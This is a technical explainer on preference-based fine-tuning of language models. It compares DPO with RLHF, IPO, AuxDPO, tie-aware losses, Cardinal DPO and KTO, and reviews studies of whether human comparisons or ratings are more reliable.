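DPO uses neither a separate reward model nor PPO's value model, and the policy generates no responses during training. For a policy the size of the largest InstructGPT, DPO's two networks, the policy and the reference model, would still have 350 billion parameters, compared with 362 billion for PPO's four. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* explains that the developer can avoid holding the reference model in memory during training by running it over the whole dataset once beforehand and storing its log-probabilities.

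Like RLHF, DPO needs pairwise comparisons, assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and uses a reference model and a parameter β. Lambert writes that people often miss that DPO learns a reward model, in the form of the policy's log-ratios. A developer can use a trained DPO model's implicit reward to score any response, including one written by another model.

Ideally, the reference model is the model that wrote the responses. Developers who use a public dataset often don't have that model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model to imitate the chosen responses and use the result as the reference model, so that the compared responses are fairly typical of what it would write.

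Because DPO does not sample new responses during training, it learns only from the pairs in the dataset, while the reward model in RLHF can score new responses to prompts that have no comparisons. The responses in DPO's pairs also stay the same while the policy changes, so late in training they may no longer resemble what the policy would generate. Online versions of DPO address this by generating new pairs from the current policy and collecting new preferences for them, which requires both sampling and some kind of judge.

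### When DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy

Rafailov and colleagues proved that implicit rewards can express any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can. The theorem requires a positive β and a reference model that gives every response a probability above zero. The proof treats rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt as one reward, since they have the same best policy. For each such group, exactly one policy has matching implicit rewards.

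So with unlimited data, a policy that can take any form, and exact minimization of the loss, DPO ends at the same policy as RLHF. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that this is true even if people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, as long as the reward model's loss reaches its minimum at finite rewards. This is because each reward function has the same loss as its best policy has under DPO, so the best policy for a reward function with the lowest loss also has the lowest DPO loss.

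The result also means that DPO is no better than RLHF at handling preferences that a single score can't capture. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of choices favor the answer without information about aid for low-income students. If a share *p* of people prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂, and single scores fit the preferences, the best policy under either method satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

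When *p* is 80%, the odds are four to one. At β = 1, training multiplies the policy's odds of leaving the information out, rather than including it, by four. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the low-income minority would almost never see the information.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this limit from having too few comparisons or too limited a network. More comparisons or more parameters can fix those problems, but neither helps when preferences go in a circle, although the cycles in Arena's votes were slight.

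### Near-certain preferences and IPO

The equivalence proof excludes infinite rewards, but minimizing the loss requires them when everyone prefers the same response. With *p* at 100%, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the choices only if the gap between the two scores is infinite. The best policy then never produces the other response, whatever the value of β, so the penalty for leaving the reference model has no effect on that pair.

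Preferences often look unanimous in a dataset, though few are. Azar and colleagues point out that if 80% of people prefer a response, a small sample may contain only choices in its favor. With three people, the chance of this is 0.8³, or 51%. Most pairs in real datasets have only one recorded choice, so the share favoring either response is 0% or 100%. The loss for such a pair has no minimum. It falls from 0.220 at a margin of 1.4 to 0.007 at a margin of 5, and keeps falling as the margin grows.

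The reward model's loss has the same flaw, but Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected by it in practice. Reward models usually don't fit their data perfectly, so the gaps between their scores stay moderate. The policy stage then applies the KL penalty to those moderate scores. DPO has no separate reward model, so developers who use it have to rely on other restraints, such as stopping training early. Lambert recalls that the field took some time after DPO's release to find learning rates low enough for it to work well.

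Azar and colleagues propose a different objective, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). In RLHF and DPO, a response's reward is in effect its log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. IPO instead uses the win rate itself as the reward, averaged over the responses it might be compared with. This keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect.

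This objective also has an exact solution, and a similar rearrangement removes the normalizing sum. The resulting loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,\qquad h=\ell_\pi(y_c)-\ell_\pi(y_r)$$

where *h*, the difference between the two log-ratios, is the DPO margin before multiplication by β. The loss is lowest when *h* equals the target 1/(2β), and rises again beyond it. In the sourdough example, with β at 0.1, the target is 5. At the start *h* is 0 and the loss is 25. After the changes of +4 and −10, *h* is 14 and the loss is 81. IPO would therefore push the two log-probabilities back toward each other, while DPO would still push them further apart.

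When several people judge the same pair and disagree, their choices pull *h* in opposite directions and it settles in between. The table shows the result for two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, with β at 0.1. Each entry is how many times as likely the preferred response becomes, relative to the other:

| Share who prefer the response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
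| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 80% | about 1 million | 20 |
| 99% | about 10²⁰ | 134 |
| 100% | no limit | 148 |

The same β restrains the policy much less in DPO than in IPO, so a developer would not use the same value for both. The important difference is in the last two rows. With IPO, a developer can always bring the policy closer to the reference model by raising β. If everyone prefers one of the two responses, IPO's best policy gives that response a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10, while DPO's gives it 100% in both cases.

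Azar and colleagues confirmed this in small simulations, without training language models. They used three possible responses, A, B and C, with one recorded choice for each pair. A was preferred to B and C, and B was preferred to C. DPO converged to always giving A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was high.

IPO also has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that it sets the same target for every recorded choice, whether the preference was obvious or marginal. This weakens the training signal from clear preferences and strengthens it for doubtful ones. The target is also relative to the reference model, so a policy can reach an IPO loss of zero and still assign the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. In the sourdough example, the rejected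 answer starts 16 ahead in log-probability and would still be 11 ahead at the target.

### Responses outside the dataset

In RLHF, the policy generates responses throughout training, and the KL penalty applies to all of them. Neither DPO nor IPO has an equivalent penalty. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that both losses control the ratio between two responses' probabilities without keeping each probability close to its reference value.

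Very different policies can have the same DPO loss, as an example similar to one by Azar and colleagues shows. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model, and the dataset compares only the first two. A policy with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 has the same loss as one with 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, because the first response is twice as likely as the second in both. The second policy nearly always gives a response that nobody has judged. At β = 1, RLHF's KL penalty would be about 0.20 for the first policy and 0.94 for the second, so RLHF would favor the second only if the reward model gave the third response a high score.

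In a real model, the outcome depends on how the network generalizes from the pairs it was trained on. The mathematics shows only that the loss doesn't rule out the bad policy.

### Policies that can't represent the best solution

The derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible combinations of prompt and response, so raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) proved that when no setting of the parameters gives the ideal policy, DPO finds the closest match to the true rewards among the implicit rewards that the policy can express. The measure of closeness depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the dataset.

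Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter θ. The probabilities are proportional to *e*^θ, *e*^(−θ) and 1, so making the first response more likely always makes the second less likely. All three start out equal. Suppose almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses. People usually prefer the first, so DPO raises θ until the implicit rewards match that preference. This lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best one. With β at 1, the numbers work out as follows:

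| Policy | First (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| RLHF with accurate rewards | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

DPO has made the policy worse than it was before training, even though the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and there are unlimited comparisons. RLHF does better with the same one-parameter policy because it uses the rewards of all three responses to set θ. If most comparisons had been between the first and second responses, DPO would have moved θ in the right direction.

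Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. These numbers account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. A penalty restricts them to values that would not change the policy RLHF finds, at least close to the reference model.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons judged by an AI model, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The model answered 25% correctly before training, 27% after DPO, 32% after IPO and 39% after AuxDPO. They also measured how much each method improved two smaller models' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. IPO did better than DPO in four of eight tests, and AuxDPO did so in all eight.

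These results show that DPO left room for improvement, but not why. A language model with billions of parameters is far more flexible than the policy in the example, and nobody has measured how much of its error comes from this kind of mismatch.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, extended the comparison to cases where the reward model is also limited. Their results assume unlimited data and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model:

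| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best solution** | Same result | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF at least as good | Either may be better |

In the top right cell, where the reward model is the main limitation, DPO does better because it doesn't use one. In the bottom left cell, online DPO, which generates new pairs from the current policy, doesn't close the gap with RLHF. When the reward model and the policy are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and ordinary DPO again give the same result, but online DPO can beat both.

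Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to fall short because its task is harder. A reward model scores a complete response, while a policy has to choose the first word by taking into account everything that might follow. Its ideal probability for "Probably" therefore depends on the quality of all the answers that could begin with that word. Their experiments supported the table's first column and top right cell. They used GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, and weakened the policy by freezing half its layers.

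The harder task may also require more data. Shi and colleagues constructed a problem with two-token responses in which only *k* of *d* features affect the reward. With *n* comparisons, the reward model's error is proportional to (*k* log *d*)/*n*, while the error of DPO's implicit reward is proportional to *d*/*n*. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constant factors.

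That advantage requires a method that searches for the best set of *k* features, which quickly becomes impractical. For a practical method, the proven error bound is the square root of (*k* log *d*)/*n*. The lower limit on DPO's error applies only when there are enough comparisons, and with that many, the practical method's bound is no better than *d*/*n*. The proof therefore shows that a reward model can need less data, but not that the usual training achieves this. In experiments with between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

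### Ties

Developers who use plain DPO usually drop pairs whose responses are similar in quality, as Meta did for Llama 3. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) first tested what happens when such pairs stay in the training data, with one response still labeled as chosen and the other as rejected.

If people are evenly split, *p* is 50% and the odds are one, so the best policy gives the two responses the same probability ratio as the reference model does. Training on tied pairs should therefore keep the policy closer to the reference model. Chen and colleagues found this in DPO models trained for translation and for summarizing forum posts, but the models trained with ties also performed worse.

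They then replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two older formulas that include ties. The statisticians Rao and Kupper assumed in 1967 that judges can't notice a difference below some threshold α. If *d* is the margin, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{first wins})=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{second wins})=\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

and the rest is the probability of a tie. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, about 1.1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. At the sourdough pair's margin of 1.4, the chosen answer would win 57% of the time, tie 35% and lose 8%, compared with 80% and 20% in plain DPO. The other formula, by Davidson, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning.

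Either formula gives a loss with one part for wins, which increases the margin, and another for ties, which moves the margin toward zero. Models trained this way on clear and tied pairs performed about as well as models trained with plain DPO on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model. They were also better at recognizing ties. On new translation pairs, with β at 0.1, plain DPO trained on clear pairs identified 87% of clear preferences but only 33% of ties. The Rao–Kupper version identified 75% of clear preferences and 72% of ties.

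People didn't label any of these ties themselves. For translation, Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and treated the two with the closest scores on an automatic quality measure as tied. For summaries, they trained a DPO model on human comparisons and, for each post, labeled the pair with the smallest margin as a tie. A person may press a tie button because they think both answers are good, because they think both are useless, or because they didn't read the answers, and these experiments don't show whether the same losses would work on such votes.

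## Comparisons and scalar ratings: what each records and which is more reliable

A developer can also ask people for scalar ratings, in which a person gives one response a number on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. A comparison differs from a scalar rating in two ways: the person sees two responses instead of one, and the answer is an order instead of an amount. A developer can vary these separately, so there are four basic formats:

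| | The answer is an order or a category | The answer is an amount |
|---|---|---|
| **The person sees one response** | Thumbs up or down | Rating from 1 to 7 |
| **The person sees two responses** | Plain choice | Graded choice, such as "slightly better" or "much better" |

Researchers call feedback ordinal if it gives only an order, and cardinal if it also shows how much better one response is. A thumbs up or down, which ChatGPT and many other chatbots offer, puts a single response into one of two classes. Two thumbs down show that both responses were bad, which a plain choice between them can't show, but not which was worse. Graded comparisons also record roughly how strong the preference is, as with the four grades Meta used for Llama 3. A person can also rate two responses while looking at both.

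Scalar ratings give only an approximate measure of how much better one response is than another. A response rated 6 isn't necessarily twice as good as one rated 3, and the step from 3 to 4 may matter more than the step from 6 to 7. A developer who averages ratings treats all the steps as equal.

Lambert's *Preference Data* describes comparisons as the usual training data and ratings as extra information that developers sometimes keep. A developer with only ratings can still build comparisons, for instance by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

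### Why developers ask for comparisons

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone gave comparisons a mathematical basis in 1927 with his law of comparative judgment. He assumed that an item makes a stronger impression on some occasions than on others, following a bell curve, and that a person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. The probability of picking the first item is then

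$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}}\right)$$

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average impressions, σ₁ and σ₂ are their spreads, ρ is the correlation between them, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest version, all items have the same spread and the impressions are uncorrelated. The formula then differs from the Bradley–Terry model only in using the normal curve in place of the logistic one.

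Thurstone's method produces a numerical scale without asking anyone for a number. If people pick the reassuring sourdough answer 75% of the time, its average impression is higher by 0.67 standard deviations of the difference between the two impressions. Distances on this scale reflect how reliably people can tell two items apart, which isn't always the same as how much the difference matters to them.

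Comparisons also avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently. Suppose a strict rater and a lenient rater agree about the order of three answers:

| Answer | Strict rater | Lenient rater | Either rater, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | +1 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | −1 |

If the strict rater scores A and the lenient rater scores B, A gets 4 and B gets 5, even though both raters would choose A in a direct comparison.

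The last column shows the scores after the usual correction, which subtracts each rater's average and divides by that rater's standard deviation (1 for the strict rater and 2 for the lenient one). This works if each rater scores many responses and the raters see responses of similar quality on average. A rater who received worse responses would look strict, and the correction would raise the scores of those responses too much.

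Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought comparisons into modern reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors made most of these choices, taking three to five seconds for each. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips by making about 900 choices themselves in less than an hour.

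"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The paper reports this as an informal observation, not an experimental result. Its experiment tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from scores, using perfectly accurate computer-generated labels of both kinds. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied greatly in size, which made the exact numbers hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better. Because the labels contained no mistakes, the experiment did not measure how reliably people give either kind.

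### Reliability in a translation experiment

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, measured the reliability of both comparisons and ratings. Researchers had earlier tried and failed to improve a shopping site's translations using 148,000 ratings from the site's users on a five-star scale, and they suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

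Kreutzer and colleagues took 400 pairs of German-to-English machine translations of sentences from TED talks, choosing pairs in which the two translations were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students rated the translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose between the two translations in each pair or said they had no preference. A quarter of the pairs appeared twice so the researchers could see how consistent each student was.

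They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| | Five-point ratings | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, with standardized ratings | 0.28 | – |
| The same, for the most consistent raters only | 0.51 (8 of 16 raters) | 0.39 (5 of 14 raters) |
| Average agreement of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

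Before any correction, comparisons and ratings were about equally reliable. Students were more consistent with themselves when choosing, but with so few raters this difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.16). They also found choosing slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 out of 10 for ease, compared with 4.8 for rating.

Raters can be individually consistent and still disagree with each other. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that this happened with pairwise choices because some pairs contained two similar or equally bad translations. Dropping the most disputed items, while keeping at least 70%, raised agreement to 0.35 for choices and 0.32 for ratings. Removing inconsistent raters helped ratings more than choices. Standardizing the ratings also corrected for differences in raters' strictness, but choices have no equivalent correction for personal habits.

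*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence that ratings are more reliable. But those figures exclude half the students who gave ratings and nine of the 14 who made pairwise comparisons.

Kreutzer and colleagues also trained a reward model on each kind of label. They compared each model's scores on new translations with an automatic measure of how much editing each translation needed to match a human one. The absolute correlation was 0.22 for the model trained on ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on choices. When they used the reward models to improve a translation system, its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with choices.

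Each pair of translations produced two ratings but only one choice, which gave ratings an advantage unrelated to reliability. The experiment doesn't support the idea that comparisons are always more reliable, but it doesn't establish that ratings are better for chatbots either. The source text limits what counts as a good translation, whereas a chatbot can answer an open question well in many different ways.

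### When ratings and choices disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested both formats on chatbot responses. They hired 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Half of them rated single responses from 1 to 7, and the other half saw pairs of the same responses and picked the better one or called them equal. For each of 500 pairs, the researchers combined the labels of three workers in each format and compared the results:

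| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices agree, including on ties | 41% |
| One format gives a tie and the other a winner | 45% |
| The formats favor opposite responses | 14% |

Bansal and colleagues count the second and third rows together as disagreement, for a total of 59%. Outright contradictions are much less common. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same response in about two thirds of cases. Still, 41% agreement is low, since two unrelated sets of labels with the same overall shares of wins and ties would have agreed on about 33% of pairs.

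Different workers did the rating and the choosing, so some of the disagreement must come from differences between them. Even within the choice task, a fourth worker agreed with the majority of the other three only 63% of the time, with half credit given when just one side called a tie. But differences between people can't explain all of the disagreement, because the AI model GPT-3.5 judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats, and its ratings and choices disagreed at a similar rate, on 58% of pairs, again mostly because of ties.

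In a follow-up, Bansal and colleagues had people rate two responses shown together, each from 1 to 7. Across 500 pairs, these ratings ordered the responses differently from the separate ratings in 58% of cases. People gave ratings both times, so the number of responses on the screen may itself affect their judgments. To measure that effect, the researchers would also have had to repeat the separate ratings and see how often the new ones differed from the first set.

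The workers' explanations suggest that the format can change what people look for. In one case, people who chose between two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. People who rated the responses separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions, and gave the other an average score.

The format used for evaluation also affected whether one reward model seemed better than the other. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from the same language model. Human workers then judged the picked responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When the workers made choices, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate from 34% to 45%, while the rating-trained one raised it to 39%. When the workers gave ratings, both reward models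 raised the win rate by 4 to 5 points. A developer who trains and tests with choices may therefore overestimate how much better choices are as training data.

### Ratings and graded choices from the same people

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the same paid annotators rate and compare responses. Each annotator saw two responses together, rated each on five qualities, including helpfulness, and then compared them on a six-point scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". Annotators could mark both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie. Three to five annotators judged most pairs.

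Under these conditions, the two kinds of label largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the graded choice and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators consistently preferred one response, a preference that the five-point scale was too coarse to record.

Annotators' agreement on the graded choices, measured by weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.49 before filtering. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair, dropped the pairs where even these were far apart, and dropped the 22% of pairs whose average was close to zero. This is higher than the 0.79 for helpfulness ratings, but much of the improvement came from removing disagreements.

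Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on the ratings and on the choices. The plain Bradley–Terry loss ignores the grade *m*, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They compared it with two losses that use the grade, where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

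The first demands a larger gap for a stronger preference. The second gives a "much better" pair three times the weight of a "slightly better" one. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which the reward model should give the better response a higher score:

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices without grades | 91.5 |
| Choices, margin loss | 91.5 |
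| Choices, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then choices with the scaled loss | 93.7 |

The 0.3-point gap between training on ratings and the best method of training on comparisons is too small to matter. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format makes little difference as long as the training uses the strength of each preference. Combining both kinds of label gave the best result. Collecting real comparisons was worthwhile, because converting ratings into comparisons worked less well in their early experiments.

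The reward model trained on ratings can also be used to filter responses. Its scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can, for example, discard every response that scores below 3. Scores from the best model trained on choices ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

The annotators also wrote down the reasons for their choices. Models trained to write out such reasons before naming the better response scored 88.1 on the test, while models trained only to name the better response scored 90.0.

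According to Lambert, HelpSteer2-Preference and its successor HelpSteer3-Preference are among the largest recent human preference datasets released for language models. Newer work suggests that the choice between ratings and comparisons doesn't always matter. In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a way to avoid giving users responses that people strongly disagree about. Their main results stayed the same when they replaced ratings with comparisons against the original model's response.

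### Why an order may not be enough

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that plain choices would be insufficient even if people made them perfectly. In their example, two models answer three prompts. On one prompt, model A corrects a dangerous error in medical advice, an improvement worth 100 units to the developer. Model B is slightly better on the other two, mostly in style, and each of these improvements is worth 0.2 units. Model B wins two of the three plain choices, even though its improvements are worth 0.4 units in total, compared with 100 for model A's.

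Their theorem says that no training method that uses only choices between responses to the same prompt can always find the model that the developer likes best. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the developer can have only two models, and these differ on two prompts. The first model is better on prompt 1 and the second is better on prompt 2.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on which response to each prompt is better. One cares more about prompt 1 and prefers the first model, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second.
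3. Both developers would make the same choices between responses, so their datasets would be identical.
4. A training method given identical data has to produce the same model for both, so it must fail one of them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues had found a similar limit for groups of people who want different things. Here the problem arises even with a single person, because improving one response can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test pairs during a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell.

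The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of preferences from how often people agree. This is strength in Thurstone's sense, which depends on how reliably people notice a difference. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the two improvements would get similar scores even though one matters far more.

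### Asking what a better response is worth

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask annotators how much they would pay to get the better response in place of the worse one. They prefer money to a rating scale because five dollars really is worth five times as much as one dollar. To train on these amounts, they adapt DPO into a method they call Cardinal DPO (CDPO). With *w* for the payment, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}}=\big(\beta\,\ell_\pi(y_c)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(y_r)-w\big)^2$$

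The margin between the implicit rewards should therefore equal the payment. In the sourdough example, with β at 0.1, the margin would equal a payment of 1.4 in standardized units if the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 4 and the rejected answer's fell by 10. A payment of 0.2 would require a difference of 2 between the two changes. Apart from a constant factor, IPO's loss is the same formula with *w* fixed at one half for every pair. IPO therefore treats strong and weak preferences alike, a drawback that CDPO removes.

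Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 of these judgments in a dataset called CardinalPrefs, using responses from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The five annotators were paid about $15 an hour and reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response. In one example with a high value (6.34), the prompt was a question about data structures and the worse response was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In an example with a low value (0.13), both responses explained the term "nuclear family" adequately.

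To check whether the amounts contained useful information, they trained one model with DPO and another with CDPO, then used each model's implicit rewards to predict payments left out of training. CDPO's squared error was 55.92% lower, which shows that the amounts follow a learnable pattern. The result is weaker evidence against DPO, since only CDPO was trained on payments.

A second test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could judge which model they preferred overall. CDPO favored a model that the annotator liked at least as well as the alternative in 90% of 401 trials, and DPO did so in 83%. This is the most direct evidence for the paper's argument, though real training involves far more than three prompts.

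In a simulation that used a reward model in place of people, CDPO achieved about 50% more reward than DPO. CDPO received the exact difference in reward for each pair, so the result shows how much accurate differences could help, but not whether people can provide them.

Finally, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the real judgments. The first five rows of the table show how often each trained model favored the response that the annotator preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style. The last row shows how often each model's responses beat GPT-4's on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

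| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on the important pairs and worse on style, which fits the theory. But most of the figures are close to the 50% that guessing would give, and Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error. The results also varied greatly with β. With β at 0.01, CDPO was right on 65% of pairs and DPO on 50%, while at 0.25 both were right on only 34%, much worse than guessing. The two methods were nearly equal on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

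The payments were hypothetical, so annotators could exaggerate them at no cost. Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments, but that research concerned other goods. People with different incomes may also name different amounts for the same improvement, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, much as Kreutzer and colleagues standardized ratings. Only one annotator judged each training pair, and in a separate check annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

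The annotators saw both responses and ranked them before naming an amount. The results therefore support recording the strength of preference in a comparison, as graded choices also do. They do not support replacing comparisons with ratings of single responses.

The theorem proves that every method fails for some preferences, but not how often this happens or how much worse the resulting model is. It also covers only choices between responses to the same prompt. An annotator could say which of two improvements on different prompts matters more, an ordinal answer that would provide some of the missing information. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tested a related idea, comparing responses to different prompts, with a reward model in place of human judges. This produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons did, especially when the responses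 to each prompt were very similar.

### Training directly on single-response labels

Showing two responses takes extra computation and interrupts the user, while a thumbs button can appear under every response. The Bradley–Terry loss and DPO both need pairs, so neither can use a thumbs up on its own. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response.

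KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to their prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, each further gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size. In KTO, the outcome is the response's log-ratio ℓ_π(*y*), and the reference point *z*₀ is the KL divergence, or the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. The loss for one response is

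$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_\pi(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if desirable}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\ell_\pi(y))\big)\big] & \text{if undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Training therefore pushes the log-ratios of desirable responses above the reference point and those of undesirable responses below it. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable responses count, respectively. If the policy moves away from the reference model in a crude way that raises many log-ratios at once, *z*₀ also rises and the loss hardly improves.

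Computing *z*₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with a response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and use zero if the average is negative. This estimate is biased but takes little compute.

Suppose two users saw the sourdough answers separately, one giving the reassuring answer a thumbs up and the other giving the vague answer a thumbs down. With β at 0.1, both weights at 1 and *z*₀ held at 2, the losses for two of the changes considered earlier are:

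| Change in the reassuring answer's log-probability | Change in the vague answer's log-probability | DPO loss | Average KTO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −10 | 0.220 | 0.341 |
| −5 | −19 | 0.220 | 0.389 |

DPO's loss can be the same whether the good answer has become more or less likely, but KTO's is higher when it has become less likely, because KTO scores each answer separately. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that good and bad answers can still both become less likely under KTO if the learning rate is too high.

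DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy gets most wrong, whereas KTO gives the most weight to responses near the reference point. The KTO weight falls from 0.25 at that point to 0.02 when β(ℓ_π(*y*) − *z*₀) is 4 or −4. A mistaken thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a response that the policy already handles well therefore has little effect, but so does a correct label on a response that the policy gets badly wrong. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes KTO as a variant of logistic regression that gives confident examples less weight.

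Despite the method's name, its usual settings involve little loss aversion. The weights on desirable and undesirable responses are both 1 by default. When one kind of label is rarer, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend raising its weight until desirable responses count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as undesirable ones in total. For tasks such as preventing toxic responses, where avoiding bad outputs is more important, they suggest giving undesirable responses more total weight.

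Most of the experiments with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) split ordinary comparisons into separate examples, labeling each chosen response desirable and each rejected one undesirable. KTO did about as well as DPO or better on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5%, compared with 40.0% after DPO.

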